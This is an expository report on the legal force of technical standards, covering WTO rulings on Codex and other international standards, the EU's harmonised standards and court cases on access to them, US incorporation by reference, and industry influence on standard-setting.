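The WTO appeal judges upheld the finding that Peru had proved its case. Yet the panel had worded its central finding as what "has not been established" about European consumers, which sounds as though the EU still carried some of the burden of proof. A complainant may therefore need less evidence than the formal rule suggests, at least when the standard itself contains a safeguard. The Codex standard did, because it required sellers to use a name that would not mislead consumers in the country of sale.

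### A body open only by invitation

Nobody in the sardines case disputed that Codex was an international standards body. Ten years later, whether a body qualified as one was a central issue in *US – Tuna II*. Fishing crews in the eastern tropical Pacific sometimes find tuna by chasing and encircling the dolphins that swim above them. The United States did not allow a "dolphin-safe" label on tuna caught this way. A regional treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), allowed the label if no dolphins had been killed. Mexico argued that the AIDCP definition was a relevant international standard and that the United States should have used it as a basis for its own rule.

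The panel accepted that the definition was an international standard, but found that Mexico had not shown it to be effective and appropriate for the American objectives. The WTO's Appellate Body overturned the first finding in 2012. The TBT Agreement does not define "international standard", so the Appellate Body drew on the agreement's annex and the ISO/IEC glossary. Under this reading, an international standard must come from a body that is recognised for its standardisation work and open to the relevant organisations of any WTO member.

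The AIDCP did not meet the openness requirement. Countries whose vessels fished in the area could join during a signing period, but after that a country needed an invitation, which the existing parties had to approve by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The judges accepted that it could be one if any country that expressed interest was invited automatically, but Mexico had not shown this. A body must also stay open at every stage of a standard's development, and its accession rules may not disadvantage some countries, on paper or in practice.

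The judges were less strict about recognition. Standardisation need not be a body's main activity, and developing a single standard may be enough. Governments or national standards bodies can provide evidence of recognition. The participation of countries in writing the standard helps, but may not be enough, because the standard will create obligations for WTO members that took no part.

Mexico's claim under Article 2.4 failed because there was no international standard. The United States also won on Article 2.2, because letting both labels coexist would have protected dolphins less well. But it lost the case because it discriminated against Mexican tuna.

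### The six principles and their legal use

The judges drew much of this reasoning from a decision that the WTO's TBT Committee, on which every member sits, adopted by consensus in 2000. It sets out six principles for developing international standards. In Locks's summary, they are:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can see the work programme and proposals, and have adequate time to comment.
- **Openness:** all WTO members have the right to take part at every level of standard-setting.
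- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process favours no supplier, country or region, and follows consensus procedures.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments in various countries, without harming competition or innovation.
- **Coherence:** bodies cooperate to avoid duplicating or overlapping with one another's work.
- **Development dimension:** developing countries get help to participate, and standards take account of their constraints.

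The panel in the sardines case had dismissed the decision as a "policy statement of preference". In *US – Tuna II*, the WTO appeal judges gave it more weight, classifying it as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties. Under the general law of treaties, courts must take such agreements into account when interpreting the original text. The decision's weight depends on how directly it bears on the term being interpreted, and the judges found that it bore directly on what "open" means and on whether a body's activities are "recognised".

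The principles are therefore an aid to interpreting the agreement. A body that follows them can more easily show that its work is recognised, while a breach of openness can disqualify it. The effect of breaching one of the other principles is less certain. Japan argued that a standard should not count if the body that wrote it had disregarded the six principles, but the judges did not go that far. They also declined to decide whether an *international* standard requires consensus, because the appeal concerned only the type of body. It is therefore somewhat unclear how the sardines ruling fits with a later reading of the agreement that relies on a decision calling for consensus.

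### ASTM, IEEE and the argument over national membership

The missing list also affects a long-running disagreement between the United States and the EU. Many widely used industrial standards come from US-based organisations whose members are individuals and companies, not countries. ASTM International writes standards for materials and products, and IEEE, a professional association of engineers, wrote the standard behind Wi-Fi.

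The American government holds that such standards are international if the process used to develop them satisfies the six principles. It wrote this position into its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020. When the three governments decide whether a standard is international, they may not consider where the standards body is based or whether it limits participation to national delegations.

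The EU prefers bodies with national membership. Its 2012 regulation on standardisation recognises three international bodies: ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom lists the same three, plus Codex, as sources of relevant international standards. Europeans argue that national membership gives each country a seat and a way to reconcile its domestic interests before it votes, whereas companies from one large market could dominate a body that anyone may join. Americans answer that under one vote per country, Europe has more than two dozen votes and the United States has one.

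*US – Tuna II* gives the American position considerable support, though it did not settle the matter. The WTO judges inferred from the missing list that the agreement was meant to encourage new standards bodies as well as established ones. They also required only a "body", which need not be an organisation with members and a constitution. If anyone in the world can join ASTM, it is hard to call it closed to the relevant bodies of WTO members.

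The same judges held that a standards body, besides being formally open, must not privilege particular interests. They also held that the more countries take part in developing a standard, the easier it is to regard the body's work as recognised. An IEEE standard written mainly by engineers from a few American companies would be open to challenge on both points. ISO and IEC standards are much harder to challenge, so a government that wants the presumption has a reason to choose them.

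### When guidelines are not a standard

A document can also fail to qualify as an international standard because of its content. In 2011 Australia passed a law requiring tobacco products to appear in uniform packaging without logos or other branding. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO. Australia relied partly on guidelines adopted under the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with about 180 parties. It argued that the guidelines were relevant international standards and that its law therefore deserved the presumption in Article 2.5.

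The panel disagreed in June 2018. According to Gruszczynski and Melillo (2018), in *The FCTC and its Role in WTO Law*, it applied four conditions that follow the agreement's definition of a standard, including that the rules be for common and repeated use. The panel found the guidelines important but held that Australia had not shown that they were a standard for plain packaging, according to Raja (2018), in *Australia's tobacco plain packaging not WTO-illegal, says WTO*. The law firm Linklaters (2018) notes that the treaty itself does not mention plain packaging and that the guidelines only recommend considering it. Whoever relies on a standard has to establish it, whether that is a complainant under Article 2.4 or a government defending its measure under Article 2.5.

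Australia still won the case. Although the treaty and its guidelines were not standards, the panel used them as evidence of the dangers of smoking and of how different tobacco controls work together. Under Article 2.2, it then weighed how much the law contributed to public health, how far it restricted trade, and how serious the consequences of failure would be. The complainants proposed four alternatives: a minimum purchasing age of 21, higher taxes, public information campaigns, and official vetting of packaging before sale. Raja reports that the panel found none would contribute as much to public health as plain packaging.

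Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed. According to *Australia*, the WTO's summary of the case, in June 2020 the Appellate Body found fault with how the panel had compared the alternatives' contributions. It still upheld the result, because none of the alternatives restricted trade less than plain packaging did. The ruling came more than eight years after Honduras first requested consultations.

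## How much the trade rules constrain governments in practice

WTO judges have ruled on only a few national measures that departed from an international standard. Those rulings matter more if other governments change their laws to avoid a dispute than if most regulators hardly think about the WTO.

*Much ado about nothing?* (2011), Downes's doctoral thesis, concluded that legal scholars' expectations of constraint under the WTO's SPS Agreement generally had no empirical basis. Many scholars had assumed that governments would feel tightly constrained. *The Impact of WTO SPS Law on EU Food Regulations* (2014), the book based on the thesis, collected their descriptions of the agreement, which included a "wrecking ball" and a sword of Damocles. In 2005 Downes, a consultant in Brussels, visited the European Commission for an industry group and argued that a proposed food law broke WTO rules. The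 official answered that he knew too little about the SPS Agreement to judge, and changed the subject. Other EU officials told Downes that international obligations were marginal to their everyday work.

### Fontanelli's case against "hardening"

Fontanelli (2011), in *ISO and Codex Standards and International Trade Law*, argues that a government that departs from a standard loses only its safe harbour. Fontanelli bases this on the burden-of-proof ruling in the hormones case, and disputes the common account that WTO endorsement "hardened" voluntary standards into binding ones.

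Fontanelli points out that a binding safety standard would stop governments from adopting rules that are either looser or stricter than the standard. WTO law uses standards almost entirely as a ceiling on protection. Some scholars, including Robert Howse, think the duty to use standards also applies to governments whose rules are looser than the standard. But to enforce the duty against a looser rule, a government would have to ask the WTO to make another country restrict trade more. Fontanelli concludes that WTO judges treat a standard as a fact, an agreed measure of how much trade restriction is necessary, and not as a tool for safety.

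This reading of the law is convincing, but a ceiling still constrains governments that want more protection than Codex offers. Fontanelli's own example, the Codex debate over a residue limit for the feed additive ractopamine, suggests as much. The countries pressing for a standard wanted to sell treated meat, while the EU and China, which had doubts about the additive's safety, were in no hurry. Fontanelli infers that a health-conscious government may prefer no standard at all to one that exporters can use against its rules. Governments would not behave this way if they thought the standard had no force.

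### Deterrence without a ruling

A government may also abandon a stricter rule it could have defended. Even if it expects to win, it has to pay for a risk assessment and years of legal work, and if it loses it may face duties on unrelated exports, as the EU did over its ban on hormone-treated beef.

Fontanelli cites several scholars on an allegation that Japan relaxed pesticide limits that were stricter than Codex limits, to avoid a trade case brought by New Zealand or the United States. Under American pressure, South Korea dropped a plan to ban "tar colours", a group of food dyes that international standards permit. The Korean case is better documented, but the account comes from the US Trade Representative, who had an interest in showing that the pressure worked. Neither example shows whether the government would have kept the stricter rule without the WTO.

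Litigation is expensive for complainants too. Fontanelli counted only five disputes by late 2011 in which the SPS Agreement was decisive. *Sound science and trade barriers* infers from the small number of cases that the agreement has limited direct impact, and adds that weak enforcement protects domestic policies, though governments may face sanctions for keeping them. But cases would also be rare if governments avoided adopting rules likely to provoke them, so the laws they did adopt are better evidence of the agreement's impact.

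### What national food laws took from Codex

In *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?*, a chapter of his book, Downes traced the Codex general standard for food additives and the Codex guidelines on vitamin and mineral supplements through national legislation around the world. He searched an FAO database of food laws, WTO notifications and reports by the US Department of Agriculture, and used online translation to check whether national rules reproduced the Codex text. He also wrote to national authorities, mostly without success. Downes calls the method "broad brush" because it could detect copying but not subtle differences in wording.

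On additives, he found that governments responded to Codex in widely different ways. Nicaragua legalized every additive that Codex accepts. China issued a standard in 2007 that followed the Codex one with a few exceptions. Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, updated its lists but kept restricting plain breads in ways that Codex does not. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU kept their own systems. When the European Commission assessed the likely impact of its new additives law in 2006, it mentioned Codex only in discussing the definition of processing aids.

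The supplement guidelines had less influence, although campaigners had warned that Codex would take vitamins off the shelves. The guidelines apply only where a country regulates supplements as food, and they base maximum doses on safety. After Codex adopted them in 2005, Thailand and India introduced stricter rules that limited doses to nutritional needs. Downes concludes that Codex standards can contribute a good deal to national law, but their influence is "neither automatic nor uniform".

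A matching text does not show why a government adopted it. Downes's notes suggest several reasons, only one of which involves the threat of a trade dispute.

| Country | What it did about additives | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Admitted imported additives on the basis of Codex standards | It had no additives law of its own |
| Australia and New Zealand | Rewrote their joint code in 2000, using Codex's food categories | They wanted less prescriptive rules |
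| Congo and Eritrea | Listed the additives allowed in fish by their EU numbers | Their exporters sell to Europe, and the EU runs aid programmes for fish exporters |
| South Korea | Dropped its plan to ban tar colours | The United States objected |
| United States | Kept its ban on the sweeteners called cyclamates, but did not block their approval by Codex | It saw no need to align its own law |

The most revealing cases are Congo and Eritrea, which copied EU law instead of Codex standards. A small country worried about a WTO complaint would copy Codex, because copying EU law brings no presumption of consistency with WTO rules. These two governments seem to have cared more about what European buyers and inspectors would accept.

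Trade law can also affect legislation without changing a rule. In 2011 the EU abandoned a reform of its law on novel foods, which covers cloned animals and traditional foods from other continents. Downes recounts in *Bringing in the Old and the New* that those involved cited WTO commitments as a key reason the EU's institutions could not agree. WTO rules seem to have made compromise harder without dictating a particular result.

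### More recent evidence

The Codex secretariat has surveyed its members every year since 2022, and 134 of them (71%) responded in 2024. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Use and impact of Codex standards* (2025), low- and middle-income countries use Codex texts more than rich countries do for every purpose, including legislation. Rich countries tend to use the texts selectively, as secondary references. The most common obstacles to using them were limited local capacity to implement them, limited resources and the time Codex takes to write them. Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025) also lists the texts' voluntary nature as an obstacle, which suggests that some officials find it hard to get a standard adopted at home when no law requires it.

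These answers come from the officials who deal with Codex, and nobody checked them against national laws. Still, the answers fit Downes's findings. If fear of litigation were the main reason for adoption, rich countries with large import markets should follow Codex most closely, because exporters have the most to gain from challenging them. Poor countries may be easier to intimidate, but a shortage of toxicologists and legal drafters explains their reliance on Codex at least as well.

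Pesticide limits show how a rich importer uses Codex selectively. EU law requires regulators to consider Codex limits while maintaining the EU's high level of protection, as the EU's food safety agency explains in *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 57th session*. In *Assessment of fall‐back MRLs for revoked CXLs previously implemented in the EU*, the agency compared EU limits for the insecticide afidopyropen in 43 food categories with Codex limits that Codex had since revoked. The two matched in about 21 categories, all at the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. The EU had never adopted the other Codex limits, nearly all of which were higher than its own. A 2026 review, *Pesticide Residues in Fruits*, finds that EU, American and Codex limits still differ substantially.

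### Pressure in WTO committees

Most pressure over standards comes from other governments' officials in Geneva and never leads to litigation. It often begins when a government notifies other governments of a draft rule. According to training slides from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, the SPS committee's guidance says governments should notify even rules that match an international standard.

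A government that objects to another's rule can raise a "specific trade concern" in the SPS or TBT committee. The other government has to explain the rule in front of the other members, and the objector can raise the matter again at every meeting. The committee cannot rule on who is right, but this process can be enough to get a rule changed. The EU, for example, complained about China's limit on sulphur dioxide in sweet white wine. Downes reports that China raised the limit from 250 to 400 milligrams per litre in 2010, which opened its market to those wines.

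Exporters can gain from a common standard even when it is no looser than the national one, so trade concerns are not always about a rule being too strict. Fontanelli describes the EU urging Brazil to use an ISO standard as the basis for its checks on imported health products, mainly because a separate Brazilian procedure would itself be a burden.

The number of trade concerns has grown. The SPS committee discussed 55 in November 2023, then a record, according to Food Safety News' *WTO sees record high for trade concerns debated at meeting on safe food* (2023). It discussed 79 in June 2026, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026), and 78 in November. The TBT committee discussed 79 that month, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

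The totals overstate how many new conflicts arise, because governments keep raising the same ones. Only seven of the 55 concerns in November 2023 were new, and *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (Whitworth, 2026) notes that old topics also dominated the latest session. This repetition suggests that many governments can tolerate the embarrassment. By May 2026, members of the WTO's Goods Council, a separate body with a similar procedure, had reported 35% of the 241 concerns raised since 1995 as fully or partly resolved, according to *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (WTO, 2026).

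Countries that want to join the WTO face stronger pressure, because existing members negotiate the terms of entry. When China joined in 2001, its accession protocol required it to immediately bring all its technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment procedures into line with the TBT Agreement. Other members can enforce such promises through the dispute system.

### Appeals "into the void"

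The WTO's dispute settlement system has been weaker since December 2019. The United States had blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, complaining that the tribunal exceeded its powers. An appeal needs three judges, but only one was left on 11 December 2019, and there are none in 2026.

A panel's ruling takes legal effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal "into the void", to a tribunal that cannot hear the case. The winner then has no binding ruling and cannot get permission to retaliate. Panama did this in January 2025, after a panel found that its restrictions on Costa Rican food breached the SPS Agreement. If the EU had been able to do the same in 1997, it could have kept its hormone ban without facing WTO-approved duties.

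In 2020 the EU and a group of other members set up a substitute for the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. They include China, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. Brazil can therefore get a binding ruling against an EU residue limit, while the United States can get one only if the EU chooses not to appeal. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to impose countermeasures on a government that appeals to the defunct body and refuses arbitration.

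The legal protection a government gains by following a standard now depends partly on who might complain. Between participants in the interim arrangement, the presumption of consistency protects a government about as much as before. Elsewhere, a government that departs from a standard faces less risk from WTO rulings and perhaps more from tariffs that a large trading partner imposes unilaterally. This may partly explain the rise in committee concerns, though unresolved complaints would have accumulated anyway.

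### Deals to accept another country's standards

Some recent bilateral deals bypass international standards. Under a framework announced in July 2025, Indonesia is to accept cars built to American safety and emissions standards, and to accept US Food and Drug Administration certificates for medicines and medical devices. In return, the United States cut a threatened tariff on Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%. South Korea already let each American carmaker sell up to 50,000 cars a year that met American safety standards instead of Korean ones, and in November 2025 it agreed to remove the cap. Britain agreed in principle in May 2025 to follow EU food safety rules, including future changes, in return for easier access to the EU market.

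The SPS Agreement also requires governments to accept foreign measures that differ from their own, but only, as Downes explains, if those measures achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection. A government that promises to accept American cars has conceded in advance that American standards do so. Indonesia can comment on drafts of a Codex standard and vote on it, but it has no vote on American vehicle rules, which American regulators can change without its consent. Indonesia can still keep its own standards for cars made at home, because accepting a foreign standard for imports need not change the rules for domestic producers. Britain's commitment covers British producers as well.

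A bilateral deal can also give an international standard more force than the WTO does. In its January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to set residue limits for three synthetic growth hormones in imported beef, and to use the Codex limits where they existed. The EU had refused to accept the same three hormones after losing its case at the WTO.

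## How European and national law make standards count

WTO rules bind governments, so standards usually reach companies through the laws of the countries where those companies sell their products. The EU has built much of its product law around standards since 1985, when it adopted the New Approach. Until then, governments had tried to agree on every technical detail in the legislation, which could take years for a single type of product. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that, under the New Approach, the law contains only "essential requirements" and European standards fill in the details.

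### The EU method step by step

The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012). They recognise three European standards bodies: CEN, which covers most products, CENELEC for electrical goods, and ETSI for telecommunications. A standard for toys would go through these steps:

1. Essential requirements: EU legislators decide what result a product must achieve. Under the Toy Safety Directive, toys for children under three must have no loose parts small enough to swallow or inhale.
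2. Request: the Commission consults interested groups on a draft standardisation request, and the member states approve it. The standards body can accept or refuse.
3. Drafting: a technical committee of national delegations writes the standard, with representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests taking part. Commission officials may attend but do not vote or draft. The toy standard describes a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and no loose part may fit entirely inside it.
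4. Assessment: the Commission checks that the finished text satisfies the request and covers the essential requirements it is meant to cover.
5. Citation: the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a toy that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity with those requirements.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after a standard is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. National inspectors can also act against a toy that meets a cited standard if they can show that it is dangerous, so the Commission's description of manufacturers who rely on such a standard as "automatically deemed compliant" is a little too strong.

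The fourth step has no counterpart in the WTO's food safety agreement, under which a new Codex standard becomes a benchmark as soon as Codex adopts it. In the EU, a public authority examines each standard before it has any legal effect. The authority can refuse a weak standard but cannot rewrite it. According to the European Commission, it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the drafters follow the correct procedure and the text matches the essential requirements.

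### Why companies treat the standard as obligatory

A manufacturer may ignore a harmonised standard and show in some other way that its product meets the law. For toys, this is expensive because the manufacturer must submit the toy to an independent testing body for approval. A manufacturer that has applied cited standards covering all the relevant requirements can instead assess its own toy and put the CE mark on it, the sign that a product meets EU law. *Common specifications*, a 2025 policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's national trade board, reports that businesses often face costly outside assessments when no harmonised standard is available.

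The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that the choice of whether to follow a standard can be largely theoretical. In its 2024 ruling on access to standards, it found that cost and administrative difficulty could make it hard or even impossible to prove compliance another way, such as through an individual expert report.

Customers can have the same effect. Fra.bo, an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings, lost its certificate from DVGW, a private German body that wrote standards for water equipment and certified products against them. German law presumed that certified fittings were lawful and did not forbid others, but nearly all German customers bought certified ones. The Court held in 2012 that DVGW had to respect the EU's rules on free movement of goods, because in practice it controlled access to the market.

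The pressure to use harmonised standards varies from law to law. Manufacturers of most machinery can assess their own products whether or not they have used these standards, so using one mainly saves them the work of building and defending a separate safety case.

### How ISO and IEC texts become European standards

The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC let the European bodies adopt an international text instead of writing their own. For each project, the European and international bodies agree on which of them will lead, then hold their ballots in parallel. If both ballots succeed, the same text becomes an international and a European standard. Members of CEN and CENELEC must then publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

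ISO 12100, which covers how to assess and reduce the risks of machinery, became EN ISO 12100 in this way. After the Commission cited it, machine builders could use it to support a claim of compliance with EU law. An engineer in Brazil who comments on an ISO draft can therefore influence what counts as compliance in Germany, even though Brazil has no role in making EU legislation.

An international standard does not always cover everything EU law requires, so the drafters of the European edition may have to add provisions. The European edition usually has an annex that matches its clauses to the law's essential requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there.

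### James Elliott Construction: a private text as part of EU law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked, making the building unusable. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The repairs cost €1.55 million, according to *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*, a note by the law firm William Fry. The builder sued Irish Asphalt.

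The RENFORCE Blog (2017) at Utrecht University explains that the contract required stone produced to the Irish standard for aggregates, the national version of a harmonised European standard. The Irish Supreme Court agreed that the stone's sulphur content breached the standard. The Irish Times' *‘Pyrite heave’ case referred to European Court of Justice* reports that the court also upheld a finding that the stone was not of merchantable quality, but set aside a finding on fitness for purpose. The builder would win under Irish law unless EU law changed the result, so the judges referred the case to the Court of Justice.

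In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union first held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by CEN, a private association. The Court's task is to interpret EU law, and it found that a harmonised standard forms part of that law. The Commission had requested the standard to implement a directive, monitored its drafting and published the reference that gave it legal effect.

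The Court left nearly every question about the contract to Irish law. The presumption of conformity exists to help products move between countries, so it did not determine whether a buyer had received merchantable goods. The builder could also prove that the stone breached the standard by methods other than the tests it prescribed. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, distinguishes two aspects of the ruling: the Court extended its jurisdiction over private standards, but did not let those standards control private contracts.

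The ruling made the European Commission more clearly answerable for texts it had not written. The Commission lists several changes it made afterwards, including a new template for requests and guidance for officials on checking standards. It also began publishing references to standards in the legislation section of the Official Journal instead of among the notices. The list also includes its handbook on standardisation, though that dates from 2015, a year before the judgment.

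Stricter checks probably slowed the system. The Commission acknowledges that rejections and late revisions were common when it relied on outside consultants to assess drafts. To catch problems earlier, it now sends officials to some committees, including the one writing standards for the EU's AI Act.

### Public.Resource.Org: who may read the standards

Standards bodies sell their standards, and charging people to read a text is harder to defend when the text is part of the law. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three concerned toys. The fourth covered a test related to nickel release from objects such as jewellery, and EU chemicals law made its use mandatory.

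The Commission refused, mainly to protect CEN's commercial interests as the copyright holder. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 5 March 2024. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission and the General Court should have recognised an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on legal certainty, openness and the rule of law. People need to be able to read the rules to check whether a product is lawful or whether they are complying themselves.

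According to Verfassungsblog, the judgment did not settle whether the EU has to publish standards in full or only release them on request, or whether they remain under copyright. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), issued on the day of the judgment, stressed that the Court had not followed its Advocate General, the adviser who had proposed excluding copyright protection altogether. By contrast, Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that the applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System" and argued that national bodies could no longer sell these documents.

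CEN and CENELEC interpreted the ruling more accurately under the law at the time, since the Court ruled on access to documents and did not abolish anyone's copyright. The lawyers may have been closer to right about the financial effect, because few customers will pay for a text they can get for free. *Is it really all about the money?*, a legal analysis of the ruling, notes that European standards bodies rely on sales to fund their work.

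Access has also been less complete than the ruling might suggest. One applicant who asked for a set of standards in 2024 waited months for a first reply, which directed the applicant to a website that requires an EU account. For one of the standards, on environmental labels, the Commission held only the cover and foreword in English, so it could not release the rest (European Commission, 2025).

The most serious consequence has been a dispute with ISO and IEC, which hold copyright in the many European standards based on their texts. They sued the Commission in December 2024. According to the notice of *Case T-631/24* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosure, considered the effect on international relations, and assessed the public interest separately for international standards. According to Kommerskollegium,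 the standards bodies offered the Commission no ISO- or IEC-based standards for citation from March 2024 until at least September 2025. The ruling therefore made it harder for international standards to enter European law.

In April 2026 the Court went further, holding that the public must have free access to the ISO methods that EU law prescribes for testing cigarettes, as IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* explains. Campaigners also want to see how standards are written. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, relied on the 2016 and 2024 rulings in a complaint about AI standards, which led to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in September 2025. The Ombudsman's November 2026 notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, reports that the Commission had been asked to make the development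 of those standards more transparent.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a commentary for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, attributes the revision partly to uncertainty over the legal status of harmonised standards and to the system's difficulty in keeping up with software. The main changes, as set out in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), are:

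- Deadlines: standards that the Commission requests would have clearer deadlines.
- Common specifications: the Commission could adopt technical rules itself as a "targeted fallback".
- Outside specifications: companies could make more use of technical documents from other organisations, subject to conditions and safeguards. Those organisations could also help with urgent or highly specialised work, and interim documents could support claims of conformity before a full standard is ready.
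- Free access: dedicated online repositories would hold the standards developed under EU law.
- Participation: European and national bodies would have stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities.

The Commission estimates that these measures together would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. It also expects savings of €300 million a year (Bonini, 2026, *Norme tecniche per le imprese*). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and they could reduce the benefit by removing the more contested parts, since the estimate covers the whole package. Even four years is slow for AI, so the provision on interim documents may matter more there than the cut in average development time.

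Common specifications are contested. Ten EU laws already allowed them by September 2025, and the Commission had proposed adding them to sixteen more. Kommerskollegium accepts them in narrow, exceptional cases but objects that the sixteen-law proposal did not clearly oblige the Commission to seek a harmonised standard first. The proposal also left unclear who would draft the specifications, whom the Commission would consult, and how far it would follow international standards, as WTO rules require. KAN, a German body for workplace safety in standardisation, published a critical assessment of common specifications in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

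The case for a fallback is that a private committee can otherwise delay a law's practical application just by failing to finish its work. The Commission is also accountable to the European Parliament, unlike a CEN committee. But if the Commission uses the fallback often, it will be writing technical rules without the engineers who volunteer on committees, and it may give them less reason to volunteer.

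In a joint statement, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business organisations said that citing technical specifications could let small firms benefit sooner from the presumption of conformity. But they warned that the system could fragment unless the Commission used common specifications and newly designated standards bodies only as a last resort. They also feared that the proposal would limit their funded role to standards that support EU legislation, and that free access to standards would use up money that now helps their experts attend meetings.

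### American law: making the standard itself mandatory

In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, which became law in 1996, directs federal agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own. An agency may make an exception if using such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it has to explain its decision to the White House budget office.

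Agencies often make a standard mandatory by naming it in a regulation, a method called incorporation by reference. They normally have to name a particular edition, and a later edition has no legal force until they approve it. This prevents a private committee from changing federal law on its own.

Toys are an exception, because in 2008 Congress made ASTM International's toy safety standard mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that the change does not improve safety. An American toy maker must meet the standard, while a European one may prove that it complies with the law in another way. The European system leaves companies more freedom but makes it less clear what they have to do.

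American courts have also had to decide whether the public may copy standards that are now law. Peter Veeck had posted online the building codes of two Texas towns, which had adopted a private organisation's model code. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the code could be copied freely as the towns' law. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 for posting standards that government regulations had incorporated by reference. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2023 that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. Like the European ruling a year later, this decision gave readers access but left the copyright in place.

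### Contracts, purchasing, insurance and negligence

A standard can also gain force without a regulator, most simply through a contract. Irish Asphalt had to supply stone that met a certain standard because it had agreed to, and a manufacturer that accepts such a term will usually demand the same from its own suppliers. Contracts can thus extend a standard to countries that have never adopted it, and to services, which the TBT Agreement does not cover.

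Governments are among the largest customers. Public procurement amounts to about 15% of the EU's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. Under EU law, a public buyer that names a standard in a tender must generally add "or equivalent" and consider a bidder's proof that its product does the same job. Under the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement, which only some members have joined, buyers are to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. A supplier can ignore the standard and lose only the contract, but such contracts may be most of the business of a company that sells mainly to hospitals or armies.

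Insurers can refuse cover or charge more if a customer does not follow a standard. Many British home insurers, for instance, ask for door locks that meet British Standard BS 3621. A homeowner with a weaker lock breaks no law, but the insurer may not pay after a burglary. Under British law, however, the insurer generally cannot use the weaker lock as a reason to refuse a claim for something a better lock could not have affected, such as a burst pipe. Insurers need enough experience of losses to know which precautions are worth rewarding, and they may not have it for a new technology.

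In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of what careful people in a trade do. A company that ignored the standard will have to explain why. If a law has made the standard mandatory, many American courts treat the breach itself as negligence, provided the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

Meeting the standard helps the defendant but does not guarantee a win. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. The owners argued that tug operators did not generally supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A company that follows a weak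 standard, including one its own industry wrote, can therefore still be liable for the harm it causes.

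## Who writes the standards, and the evidence of industry influence

Many of the people who write technical standards come from companies, which know the products and can pay for the time. This creates a risk of capture, in which a rule-making body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to regulate. Critics have alleged capture in the writing of food and tobacco standards, and more recently in the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act.

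Industry capture does more damage when a standard has legal weight, because exporting countries can then use a loose Codex limit to challenge governments that want a stricter one. But capture is hard to prove. An attendance list does not show whether anyone changed the text, and a standard that suits an industry may also suit the governments that approved it.

### How companies gain influence

Berman, in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, argues that capture of a standards body often happens legally, through one-sided information rather than corruption. Regulators may depend on industry for their knowledge of a subject, which Berman calls information capture, or hear mostly from one side, which is representational capture.

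Companies can take part in Codex meetings through national delegations. Each member country has one vote but can bring advisers, and many governments bring company employees. Although only governments have votes, as defenders of Codex point out, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) note in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* that anyone on a delegation may be able to vote when standing in for the country's representative. Committees also prefer consensus to voting, so the adviser who drafts a delegation's comments may have more influence than the person who holds its vote.

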